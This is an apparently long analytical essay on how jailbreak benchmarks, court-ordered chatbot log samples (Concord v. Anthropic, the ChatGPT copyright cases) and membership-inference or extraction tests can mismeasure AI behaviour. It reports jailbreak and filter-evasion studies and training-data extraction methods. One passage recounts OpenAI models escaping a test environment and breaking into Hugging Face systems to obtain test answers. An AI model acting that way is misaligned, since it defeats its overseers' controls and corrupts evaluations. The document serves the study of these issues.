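Many recent evaluations count blocks as failed attacks. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) tested whether five commercial systems would reveal sensitive biomedical information in response to 480 adversarial prompts. The provider of GPT-5.6-Sol blocked 93 of the prompts. The model gave detailed information in 103 cases, which is 21.5% of all prompts and 26.6% of the 387 that received a response. Zhu and colleagues use the first figure as their main result because they want to measure the whole deployed system, and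 report the second as a check.

The deployed GPT-5.6-Sol system, with its filter, had a lower measured rate of detailed information than Gemini 3.1 Pro (36.7%), for which the study observed no blocks. Without the filter, the order could reverse if more than 73 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 93 blocked requests would have produced detailed information, which corresponds to a selection ratio below about 0.63. If all 93 would have done so, its rate would be 40.8%.

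Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, automatically count empty responses as refusals. They also ran a filter that replaced each blocked answer with a fixed sentence, so they could count exact matches and separate the filter's blocks from the model's refusals. In one test of 100 attacks, the filter blocked 28 and the model itself refused another 34. An outsider testing a commercial system may not know the exact wording of its block messages and could confuse blocks with refusals.

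A block may also come too late to prevent harm. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested AI agents on office tasks, such as approving payments, and gave each forbidden task a permitted counterpart. It counts a provider's block on a forbidden task as safe unless the agent had already done the harm, and it counts a block on the permitted counterpart as a failure to finish the work. A filter that blocked everything from the start would therefore score perfectly on safety and zero on usefulness.

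*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which evaluates AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, counts refused runs on its attack benchmark as failures but reports the refusal rate separately, so readers can see how much of a low score might come from refusals and blocks. The main measure in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts both provider blocks and technical errors as refusals across about 215,000 responses, so an unreliable connection could make a model look safer.

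Confusing server errors with safety refusals has already led to at least one correction. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) had a Claude model and other models attack a deliberately insecure computer system. Of 1,135 calls to Claude, 91 (8.0%) failed because the provider's servers were overloaded, but an earlier draft recorded these failures as safety refusals. The error codes identified the real cause. The response times were consistent with it, as failed calls took about half a second and normal responses took at least two seconds.

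Even the total number of failed requests can be unclear. *Security study based on the Chatgptplugin system* (2025) reports 173 failed requests in its text but 159 in its table. It attributes 49 failed requests to rate limiting.

Blocks can largely determine a measured success rate. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested 25 models on 600 logic puzzles hidden in fictional documents. The puzzles test ability and are not attacks, yet a content filter blocked 585 of the 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1, and another attempt failed for technical reasons. The model solved 10 of the 14 puzzles it answered, or 71%, but its published success rate is 1.7% because that rate counts all 600 attempts. The worst-case bounds are 1.7% and 99.3%. Eisner therefore presents such scores as lower bounds and counts blocks separately from technical failures.

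Whether a puzzle in *EnigmaForge* was blocked also depended on how it was presented. Claude Opus 5 returned no answer to any of the 120 puzzles in formal notation but answered some of those written as prose. Its average over the answered puzzles therefore covers a different mix of puzzles from the full test.

### When the filter blocks the judge

A provider can also block inputs to the model that judges the outputs. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) used Gemini to classify videos, and Google's safety system refused to process about 1.1% of the inputs. Among inputs found through searches, the block rate was about 4.8% for nudity and close to zero for topics such as gambling. The blocks probably lowered the measured amount of harmful content most in the categories where the audit was looking for it. Counting every blocked or unreadable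 item first as harmful and then as harmless moved the main results by 1 to 3 percentage points, so the overall conclusions held.

The gaps were more concentrated in *Code as a Weapon* (2026), which used five models as judges to classify prompts that might request malicious code. A provider's filter blocked 123 prompts sent to one judge, and 115 of them came from a single source of 520 prompts. The study excludes blocked prompts when it calculates that judge's rates, so the judge's figures for this source cover only 78% of the prompts and omit many that the filter classified as clearly harmful.

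*BELLS-O* (2026), which tests how well AI systems detect harmful text, counts a provider's block as a verdict of "harmful", so blocking a harmless prompt is a false alarm. Written refusals and cut-off replies contain no usable verdict, so the study excludes them and reports their share. Its jailbreak files did not record why each response had ended, so the researchers had to infer the blocks from empty replies by Claude models. Saving the provider's status code with each response avoids this guesswork.

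### FORTRESS and its unpublished prompts

FORTRESS is a test by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations for AI. It contains 1,010 adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, of which 500 are public. Each prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contains harmful details. A panel of three AI judges answers these questions, and a model's risk score is the average percentage answered yes. The score therefore measures how severe the answers are as well as how often attacks work.

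*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on the public prompts, while Scale Labs' *Fortress* leaderboard uses both the public and private prompts. If every prompt has equal weight, readers can calculate the average score on the 510 private prompts from the two scores.

| Model | Public prompts | All prompts | Private prompts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 12.96 | 11.9 |
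| o1 | 21.69 | 19.38 | 17.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.41 | 56.06 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.05 | 74.39 | 70.8 |

All four models score higher on the public prompts. For DeepSeek R1, the gap between the two parts is about 7 points. A random split of the prompts would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, even if scores varied as much as a 0-to-100 scale allows. The public part therefore probably doesn't represent the whole very well, although a change in the models or judges between the two sets of tests could explain some of the gap.

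The models' ranking differs much less between the two sets of prompts than their scores do. Across 12 models with scores in both sources, only o4-mini and Llama 3.1 405B change places, and they were 0.05 points apart on the public prompts. Either set would therefore give nearly the same guidance to someone choosing between models, but the public prompts would overstate how much harmful detail DeepSeek R1 provides by almost 4 points.

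Outside researchers can run the 500 public prompts, for example with *FORTRESS* in Inspect Evals, a British government library of tests. Without the leaderboard, they would know little about the other 510, and the worst-case bounds for DeepSeek R1's overall score would run from 39 to 89. They could safely extend the public results to all 1,010 prompts only if they knew that Scale AI had picked the public ones at random, either overall or within categories of known size.

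A good match at release may not last. Developers can train later models on the public prompts, deliberately or by accident, which would make these models look safer on them. Beyer and colleagues show that a model trained to resist attacks from one dataset appears more robust on similar data. They propose that test makers release fresh prompts regularly, perhaps every quarter. Comparing public and private scores can help detect contamination, but the comparison must allow for the original gap. If older models score 7 points higher on the public prompts, equal scores from a similar new model may already be a warning sign.

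Even the full set would not show how often ordinary harmful requests succeed, because Scale AI's testers kept revising their prompts until an attack worked on one of the models they were using. Knight and colleagues spread this work across several developers' models to avoid favouring one of them. This makes comparisons fairer, but the prompts are still not typical.

### Why providers withhold outputs

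Providers have good reasons to withhold some material. Successful attacks and the answers they produce can help people cause harm, and real conversations can contain personal information. Providers also withhold training data, and courts have had to order them to disclose some chat logs.

Published tests can also lose their value if models learn the answers, and models may even seek them out. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a recent incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the solutions to a cybersecurity test.

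### Partial remedies

The provider of a test can run it on the full set of prompts and publish the results, as Scale AI does with its leaderboard. The results then cover the whole set, not just the released part, without exposing the private prompts. A model's developer could similarly rerun blocked attempts with the filter off in a secure setting and publish the results. Readers would still have to trust the organisation that ran the test, which is harder when it has an interest in the result.

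Access for vetted evaluators reduces that problem. Scale AI has worked since February 2025 with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The company builds and runs the tests, and the government contributes expertise and interprets the results. Outside readers may still see little of this work. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), government institutes are expected to share their results at least confidentially with partners, and to remove some details from any public version.

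A provider can also publish counts while withholding the text. Zhu and colleagues plan to redact sensitive prompts and answers in *BioDisclose* but keep each record's category, response status and disclosure label. Other researchers can then recalculate the success rates with and without blocked requests, but they cannot check the labels against the redacted text.

In the invented example, the provider could rerun a random 100 of the 400 blocked attempts with the filter off. If 40 succeeded, about 160 of the 400 would have succeeded without the filter, and the model's overall success rate would be (120 + 160) / 1,000, or about 28%. The margin of error for these 1,000 attempts would be about 3 percentage points, compared with a range of 40 points before the rerun. The provider would only need to publish the number of attempts it reran and the number that succeeded, and a vetted evaluator could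 confirm that it had chosen the attempts at random.

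## Samples of chatbot logs in two copyright cases

In two American copyright cases, copyright owners and a chatbot's maker disagree about how often the chatbot reproduces the owners' text. Nobody could read every conversation, so the courts had to decide which logs would represent the rest. Those decisions limit what any rate calculated from the logs can show.

The music publishers Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023, and the case, *Concord v. Anthropic*, is now before a federal court in California. They say that Anthropic trained its chatbot Claude on the lyrics of 499 of their songs without permission, and that Claude repeats those lyrics to users. Anthropic says that it has long had safeguards against reproducing lyrics. To measure attacks, one can count each request for lyrics as an attempt and each output that reproduces them as a success, although many people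 who ask for lyrics may not be trying to get past a safeguard.

### Three sets of records about song lyrics

The evidence includes three sets of prompt-output records, each of which pairs one message to Claude with Claude's reply.

| Records | How they were chosen | What they can support |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,659 | The publishers picked them from their own investigation | Proof that Claude reproduced lyrics, but no rate |
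| About 15,000 | Anthropic searched six months of logs for the songs in the suit | A minimum number of reproductions |
| 5 million | A random draw from each of two periods | Rates for users' prompts, after weighting |

The smallest set contains the records the publishers chose to rely on. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), the publishers had by then handed over all of these records but withheld the rest of their investigation, which presumably included the failed prompts. If all 4,659 records were successes, they could be 93% of 5,000 attempts or 0.9% of 500,000. Failures had almost no chance of entering this set, so the selection ratio is very large and the observed rate would be close to 100% whatever the target rate.

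Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) states that Claude gave exact or nearly exact lyrics for all 499 songs when investigators asked for them directly. A song counts if any attempt at it succeeded, so the success rate per attempt could be far below 100%. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, 100 attempts per song would produce at least one success for every song about 99% of the time.

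The publishers argue that a company is liable for copies it delivers to a copyright owner's investigator, just as it is for copies it delivers to anyone else. If the court agrees, one verified output per song is enough for this part of their case. But to argue that infringement is easy or widespread, they need a rate, or at least a count of users' outputs.

Anthropic found the 15,000 records by searching the logs for the songs in the suit. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) describes searches for strings of lyrics and for song titles near phrases such as "words to". A title search can find refusals as well as successes, but a lyrics search favours successes because it mostly finds records that contain lyrics, though it also finds prompts in which users pasted lyrics.

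Suppose, with invented numbers, that users made 1,000 requests for these songs and 200 succeeded. The title search finds 60% of both the successful and the failed requests, and the lyrics search finds 95% of the successes that the title search missed. The combined set then contains 196 successes and 480 failures. Its success rate is 29%, compared with a true rate of 20%.

The keyword set is more useful than the random sample for counting individual cases, most of which the random sample will miss. Because the keyword search covered the whole six months, each verified reproduction adds one to a minimum total for the period. The publishers therefore planned to use the 15,000 records as evidence of copying by particular users, and told the court that the set was not a "sample" in any sense.

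The 5 million records come from a much larger collection, which *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* (Chen, 2025) describes as hundreds of millions of records from Claude.ai between 22 September 2023 and 22 March 2024. A random sample of these records can be used to estimate both the share of all records that involve lyrics and the share of lyric requests that succeed. The first rate could be tiny even if guardrails were very weak, because most people use Claude for other things.

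Sampling individual records also makes it impossible to calculate a success rate per user. Someone who asks for a song five times and succeeds on the fifth leaves five separate records, and a random sample of about 1% of records will seldom include more than one of them.

### How many records a rare event requires

In March 2025 the court ordered Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant" sample. Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, pointed out that this term normally describes the result of a test rather than a sample, and took the court to mean a sample large enough to estimate how often users asked for lyrics. She calculated its size with a standard formula:

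*n* = *z*²(1 − *p*) / (*p* *e*²)

Here *n* is the number of records needed, *p* is the expected share of records that are lyric requests, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The margin of error, *e*, is relative to *p*, so with *p* at 0.006%, a 25% margin means an interval from 0.0045% to 0.0075%. Both sides used this value of *p*, which gives the following results.

| Relative margin of error | Records needed | Expected lyric requests among them |
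|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.02 million | 61 |
| 11.3% | 5.01 million | 301 |
| 5% | 25.6 million | 1,537 |

When an event is this rare, the relative margin of error is very nearly 1.96 divided by the square root of the expected number of hits. Precision therefore depends on how many lyric requests the sample contains, and very little on the fraction of the logs it covers.

According to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), Anthropic offered 1 million records, based on a 25% margin, and the publishers asked for 24.5 million, based on a 5% margin. The formula gives 25.6 million for a 5% margin. The difference is probably due to the finite population correction, which slightly reduces the sample needed when it makes up a noticeable part of the population. With *N* records in total, the corrected size is *n* / (1 + *n*/*N*).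 This equals 24.5 million if *N* is about 566 million, which fits Chen's "hundreds of millions". This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic. Rounding could also explain the difference, since a prevalence of 0.00627%, rounded to 0.006%, would give 24.5 million without any correction.

The publishers objected to using one assumed prevalence for everything, because they wanted to study several kinds of prompt and output, some much rarer than others. The objection is sound, since the formula guarantees its margin of error only for an event with the assumed prevalence. For an event a tenth as common as a lyric request, 5 million records would contain about 30 cases, and the margin of error would be 36%.

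Anthropic replied that the publishers were contradicting themselves. They had alleged in their complaint that millions of Claude records contained the word "lyric", but now compared lyric requests to lightning strikes. Anthropic also argued that a larger sample would cost more to process and review than the extra precision was worth. If lyric requests had been as common as the complaint suggested, 1 million records would have been enough. At a prevalence of 0.06%, they would have contained about 600 requests and given a margin of error of 8%.

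Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen, who handled disputes over evidence in the case, questioned both sides' experts in May 2025. The publishers' expert accepted margins from 5% to 25%, and Chen accepted margins from 10% to 50%. The judge chose 11.3%, which is within both ranges and corresponds to a sample of 5 million records. She also struck the paragraph of Chen's declaration that defended the 25% margin. Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format the declaration's citations, and Claude had given one real article a false title and false authors. The judge wrote that the error weakened the declaration's credibility and had influenced her conclusion.

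Only the 300 or so lyric requests among the 5 million records bear on whether the guardrails work. If 20% of those requests produced lyrics, a hypothetical figure, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 10 points for the 61 requests expected in Anthropic's smaller sample. An estimate for the 499 songs alone would be even less precise, since most lyric requests may concern other songs. One of Anthropic's lawyers told the court that the sampling was "really aimed at not the Works in Suit".

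The 0.006% prevalence was an assumption, and it fits poorly with some other counts. It would imply about 34,000 lyric requests for all songs in a collection of 566 million records, yet the keyword search for just 499 songs found 15,000 records. Either the assumed prevalence was too low, or many of the keyword records were not ordinary requests for lyrics. Some may have been the publishers' own tests.

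Two other counts in the case do not show how often Claude reproduced an existing song. Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers file amended lyrics lawsuit against Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to the amended complaint, "lyric" appeared in more than 170,000 records over nine days in September 2023. The word also appears when people ask Claude to write a new song. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on 'fair use' defence*, the publishers' lawyer told the court that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for such "synthetic" lyrics in six months.

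### Half the sample from the first 27 days

The parties also disagreed about which days to sample. The publishers proposed fixed sets of calendar days before and after they filed the suit. Chen objected that weekday and weekend users behave differently, that Claude's user base was growing quickly, and that the days around the filing might contain the publishers' own tests. Anthropic wanted to sample from the whole six months, with every record equally likely to be selected.

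The court ordered two random samples of 2.5 million records each, divided at the date of the suit. The first covered the 27 days from 22 September to 18 October 2023, and the second covered the 156 days from 19 October 2023 to 22 March 2024. Even with constant traffic, a record from the earlier period would have been almost six times as likely to be sampled as one from the later period. The number of users was growing, so the real imbalance was probably larger.

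This design is good for comparing the two periods. At the agreed prevalence, each half of the sample should contain about 150 lyric requests, giving a relative margin of error of 16%. If every record had had an equal chance of selection, and traffic was steady or rising, at most about 15% of the sample, or about 45 lyric requests, would have come from before the suit.

An estimate of the overall rate, however, must weight each half of the sample by its period's share of all records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lyrics appear in 0.012% of earlier records and 0.004% of later ones, and that the earlier period supplied a tenth of all records. A sample of 2.5 million records from each period would then contain 300 earlier records with lyrics and 100 later ones. Pooling them gives 400 in 5 million, or 0.008%. The correct rate is 0.1 × 0.012% + 0.9 × 0.004%, or 0.0048%, so the pooled rate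 is two-thirds too high.

Weighting removes that error but makes the estimate less precise. In this example, the weighted estimate has a relative margin of 15%, compared with about 13% for a simple random sample of 5 million records. Calculating the weights requires the number of records in each period, which Anthropic has. The court allowed Anthropic to keep its detailed usage figures confidential, so an outside reader may not be able to check them.

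### The publishers' own prompts in the sample

A random sample is representative of the logs, but the logs include prompts from the publishers' investigators. If the claim is about ordinary users, these prompts are not part of the relevant population. Lyric requests are so rare that these prompts could greatly affect the results.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the earlier period contained 50 million records and that investigators entered 3,000 prompts for lyrics in those weeks. The half of the court's sample drawn from that period would contain 5% of its records. At the agreed prevalence, it would include about 150 lyric requests from ordinary users, along with about 150 from the investigators, so half of the lyric requests would come from one side in the lawsuit. A larger random sample would include more of both kinds in the same proportions.

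Anthropic asked for the investigators' usernames so it could separate their prompts from other users', but the publishers refused. American law protects "work product", material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, because it can reveal their thinking. The judge worried that the usernames would let Anthropic find every prompt the investigators had written.

She instead ordered the publishers, in October 2025, to disclose three numbers about the 5 million records. These were the number of records that came from the publishers or their agents, the number of those prompts that produced lyrics, and the number that met a guardrail or otherwise failed. The numbers are enough to calculate a rate for everyone else without identifying a single prompt, provided that the publishers' prompts were all requests for lyrics:

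other users' success rate = (all successes − publishers' successes) / (all requests − publishers' requests)

### The fight over failed prompts

Even if the publishers' investigation is weak evidence about ordinary users, it could show how easily a determined person can get lyrics out of Claude. Measuring that requires counting the failed prompts as well as the successful ones.

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic asked for every prompt and output in the publishers' investigation, along with the settings. It argued that the allegation that Claude readily reproduces lyrics would fail if the successes had come only after hundreds of failed attempts. The judge denied the request at that stage. She found it too broad and agreed with an earlier decision in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, another copyright case, that such prompts were protected. The publishers had cited their outputs only as examples, and it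 was not yet clear how they would try to prove that infringement was easy or common.

By October, the publishers had made clear that they would use their investigators' successes as evidence that the guardrails did not work. *No Bartz II* (2025), a post on the law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports that the judge then ruled that fairness required letting Anthropic show how often the guardrails "did not fail". The publishers had to provide some overall figures about their investigation, in addition to the three numbers about the random sample.

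The two sides next disagreed about whether the publishers had to disclose the same three numbers for the 15,000 keyword records. Anthropic argued that it could not assess the publishers' positive results without the "denominator", the total number of attempts. In its view, the publishers could not use successes from the set as evidence while keeping the failures secret.

The publishers replied that they had already handed over their own copies of the records they meant to use, and would rely on the keyword set only for outputs to other users. They feared that Anthropic could infer from the numbers which prompts in such a small set were theirs. They also warned that the figures would be misleading because the set came from targeted searches, so nobody could extrapolate from it to Claude's users in general.

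The publishers were right that the success rate of their prompts within the keyword set can't be reliably extrapolated to other users. It may not even match the success rate of their whole investigation. But one group's prompts don't have to be representative of anyone else's to be removed from a count. Without the numbers, a reader of the 15,000 records could mistake the publishers' successes for those of users. In November, the judge extended her order to the keyword set, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025).

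A December order went further, requiring the publishers to produce all the prompts and outputs, "negative as well as positive", from the investigation they carried out after filing the suit. This included prompts that lawyers had drafted for investigators to enter. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) defends the ruling by comparing an investigator who succeeds with 1% of prompts to one who succeeds with all of them. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production* (2026) notes that the order was the court's third ruling on some version of this issue.

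When all the attempts are counted, the publishers' success rate measures how well their own methods worked during that period. It still doesn't estimate the rate for ordinary users, who may ask more casually or never try again after a refusal. *Split decision* cites a British case between Getty Images and Stability AI, in which the court also distinguished outputs produced by investigators from those obtained by users.

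### Results from the sample in 2026

In 2026 both sides asked District Judge Eumi Lee for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The publishers' motion relies heavily on outputs from their own investigation. Anthropic argued in its April filing that the publishers' agents prompted many of the outputs they complain about, according to *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), a summary by PayAuthors, a site that tracks such cases.

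Infobae's *Un juez de California decidirá si Anthropic puede usar letras de canciones* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's analysis of the 5 million records, the publishers or their representatives had made more than 83% of the requests that led Claude to reproduce lyrics from the songs in the suit. Anthropic said many of those requests were attempts to get around its filters.

The 83% is the publishers' share of the successful requests for lyrics, and it doesn't measure how often requests succeeded. Suppose the sample contains 400 requests for lyrics, of which 120 succeeded, and the publishers made 100 of the successful ones. If the publishers made 200 of the 400 requests, they succeeded 50% of the time and other users succeeded 10% of the time. If the publishers made 333, both groups succeeded about 30% of the time. The publishers' share of the successes is 83% in both cases.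 Distinguishing between these cases requires the number of publishers' prompts that failed, which the October order made available to Anthropic.

The 83% figure is still strong evidence against treating every reproduction in the sample as ordinary use. Leaving out the publishers' successes would reduce the number of reproductions to about a sixth. The figure's precision depends on how many reproductions there were. Its 95% interval would be about 52% to 98% if it came from 10 out of 12 reproductions, and about 79% to 87% if it came from 250 out of 300.

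The split between the two periods could also affect the publishers' share of reproductions. Suppose the sample contains 100 reproductions, 83 by the publishers (70 from before the suit) and 17 by other users (5 from before the suit). If each earlier record stands for 20 records and each later one for 200, the weighted totals are 4,000 for the publishers and 2,500 for other users, which lowers the publishers' share from 83% to 62%. If most of the publishers' successful tests took place after the suit, weighting could instead raise their share above 83%.

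PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026) reports that Anthropic's September reply cites an expert who calls its current guardrails "extremely effective". The 5 million records end in March 2024, and Anthropic says it has strengthened its guardrails since then. The records can therefore show how Claude behaved in the period they cover, but not whether the expert is right about the current guardrails.

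Judge Lee heard the arguments on 21 October 2026 but did not rule that day. *'I Can't Get An Answer'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that at another hearing nine days later, the judge was frustrated at not getting clear answers about which categories of outputs were at issue. The publishers' motion deals separately with lyrics that users directly requested, lyrics produced in response to other prompts, and "new" lyrics based on existing songs. A sample can produce a very different success rate for each category, so the parties would have to agree on what counts as a success before they could agree on a rate.

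### The ChatGPT logs

The litigation against OpenAI in a New York federal court raised the choice between search hits and random logs even more directly. News publishers, including The New York Times, wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In November 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million logs with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed searching that sample and producing only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, but the court rejected the proposal. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

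Search hits from a random sample are more informative than search hits of unknown origin, because the size of the sample is known. Suppose the search returned 10,000 conversations and people found copied articles in 2,000 of them. Dividing by the 10,000 hits would suggest that ChatGPT copies articles in 20% of conversations. Dividing by the 20 million conversations in the sample gives 0.01%, which is a correct minimum for the sample.

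The 0.01% remains a minimum because a search can miss altered passages. People who receive only the hits cannot count those misses, just as the human checks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could not find successes that the automatic judge had overlooked. With all 20 million logs, they can read a random sample of the conversations the search did not return. If they read 100,000 and found no copying, up to about 600 cases could still remain among the rest, at 95% confidence. The rate could then be as high as 0.013%, rather than 0.01%.

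Search hits are also a poor measure of how often requests for articles succeed. A search for passages from the articles finds answers that contain them but misses refusals, which raises the measured success rate. Adding searches for the newspapers' names would bring in some refusals, but only in cases where the user named the newspaper. With the full sample, both sides can test different search rules and see how much the rate changes.

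Each of OpenAI's logs is also a whole conversation, while each of Anthropic's records contains a single prompt and its output. If each of five prompts in a conversation had an independent 1% chance of producing copied text, the success rate would be 1% per prompt but 4.9% per conversation. Anyone comparing the two companies' rates would first have to convert them to the same unit.

In March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text. If those logs are all the logs from their period, or a random sample of them, they can show how ChatGPT behaved without the filter. They could also narrow the worst-case bounds on what the filter later blocked, though changes in the model or in users' requests would weaken the comparison.

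Adding the older logs to a later sample would create the same weighting problem as the two halves of Anthropic's sample. If all 20 million logs in the other sample were from after the filter was added, the older logs would make up about four-fifths of the combined set, and a pooled rate would mostly reflect ChatGPT without its filter.

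## Attacks that recover training data

AI companies seldom publish lists of the texts they trained their models on. Membership inference is an attack that guesses whether a particular text was in the training data. Extraction gets the model to reproduce text from that data, as users did with song lyrics in the chatbot logs. Without the training list, evaluators of membership inference have to guess which texts the model was trained on and which it wasn't, and evaluators of extraction have to choose which books to try. Both decisions can change the result a great deal.

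### How a membership test goes wrong

A membership inference attack scores every text and labels those beyond some threshold as members. The simplest score is how well the model predicts the text. Models tend to predict text better if they have trained on it. Researchers usually report the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing, or the share of members the attack catches while wrongly flagging a fixed share of non-members, such as 1%.

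In a sound test, someone sets aside a random part of the data before training, so that members and non-members differ only in whether the model trained on them. Evaluators who come to a finished model without its training list have often done the following instead:

1. Choose a source the model almost certainly trained on, such as Wikipedia.
2. Take articles from before the date when the training data ends, and label them members.
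3. Take articles from after that date, which the model cannot have seen, and label them non-members.
4. Run the attack and measure how well it separates the two groups.

The labels may all be right, but the groups now differ in age as well as membership. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack responds only to whether a text mentions recent events. It flags 600 of 1,000 old articles that were in the training data and 50 of 1,000 new ones that were not, so it seems to catch 60% of members with 5% false alarms. If the evaluator also had 1,000 old articles that the developer had left out of training, the attack would flag about 600 of those too. The attack therefore can't tell an author whether a model trained on her 1995 novel.

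Old non-members had no chance of entering this test, so weighting cannot repair it.

### Baselines that never consult the model

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed how common the problem was. The researchers tried to separate members from non-members in eight published test sets, using simple classifiers that did not use the model. These "blind" baselines beat the best published attack on all eight.

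| Test set | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia pages from before 2017 | Pages from 2023 on | Members caught at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books memorised by GPT-3 | Books first published from 2023 on | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Wikipedia text from before March 2020 | Text from after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
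| Temporal arXiv | Research papers from before July 2020 | Papers from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, month against month | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Image captions, mainly in English | Captions translated into English | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
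| Gutenberg | Old books put online before February 2019 | Old books put online later | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, checking the latest date mentioned in each text identified 52.3% of members, more than the best attack did. A classifier based on word counts identified 94.7%. For the papers from before March 2023, the baseline guessed "member" whenever a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later.

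Narrowing the gap in time reduced the difference but did not remove it. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March, or a marker from the template of a conference with a March deadline.

Groups matched on other features also differed in detectable ways. LAION-MI uses captions that a classifier found hard to tell apart on average, but the translation program almost never produced certain characters, such as Cyrillic letters, that appeared in a few of the original captions. In the Gutenberg set, both groups contained books from 1850 to 1910, but the website had changed the ending of a link in its preface from ".htm" to ".html". Even with the formatting ignored, the baseline identified 16.6% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate.

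The comparison was not quite even, because most of the baselines learned from labelled members and non-members, which a real attacker would not have. On three test sets, they beat the attacks by less than one point. But the argument doesn't depend on the baselines winning. A blind baseline doesn't use the model, so if it scores well above chance, a similar score from an attack is no evidence that the model leaked anything. The score doesn't show that the attack failed either, since the attack may have used some real information from the model along with the dates. Das and colleagues conclude that these test sets should probably be discarded.

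### Tests with randomised members

Instead, they recommended models whose developers had split the data at random, such as those trained on the Pile, a public collection of text with an official test portion. But removing duplicates can spoil a random split, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench*. If both copies of a rare document fall in the training portion, deduplication removes one, but if both fall in the test portion and the evaluator checks that portion only against the training data, both survive. The two groups then contain different proportions of repeated text. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meeus and colleagues in which a word-counting classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some test sets filtered in this way.

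Wang and colleagues' own solution uses the order of the training data. The developers of Pythia, a family of open models, shuffled the data and published both its order and copies of the models saved during training. Wang and colleagues took a copy from near the end of the first pass through the data. Because the data was shuffled, the text used before that point and the text not yet used are random samples of the same data. Four blind baselines scored between 0.490 and 0.505, as expected if the two groups match.

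Six published attacks did no better. Across five model sizes, their 30 AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.013, and none was significantly above 0.5. On the smallest model, one attack identified 2.5% of members at a 1% false positive rate, but this was the highest of 30 such results, so the winner's curse may explain much of the excess over 1%. The attack's advantage also shrank on larger models.

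These results make it likely that much of the earlier success came from mismatched groups, but they don't show that models leak nothing. An AUC of 0.513 with that standard error is compatible with a true value of about 0.54. The test covers mainly English web text and models of at most 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It also measures an average over random pieces of text, and Wang and colleagues note that attacks may still work on some parts of the data, such as computer code. They also report that Hayes and colleagues have since succeeded at membership inference against language models using a much stronger attack, which requires training many comparison models. Wang and colleagues didn't have the resources to do this. At least some models therefore contain information about which texts they were trained on, though attacks that use less computation have trouble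 extracting it.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, extend testing to later stages of training, using a family of models whose developers published all the data. They match members and non-members on three features and search the training data to confirm that the non-members are absent. They also provide a deliberately mismatched version, so that running an attack on both shows how sensitive it is to the mismatch. Matching on three features can still leave others unequal, as it did in LAION-MI, so blind baselines remain a useful check.

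### How much of a book a model can reproduce

A comparison group matters less for extraction attacks, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage word for word by chance. Extracting such a passage therefore also shows that it was in the training data. Failure to extract a passage shows very little, since the model may have trained on it without memorising it, or may have memorised it but not reproduced it under that attack.

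In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 openly downloadable models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it can be low even when each token is likely. If the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, the whole continuation would have a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%.

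The control runs applied the same procedure to books published after the models were trained, and to Phi 4, a model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books. Almost nothing passed the threshold except copyright notices and famous quotations.

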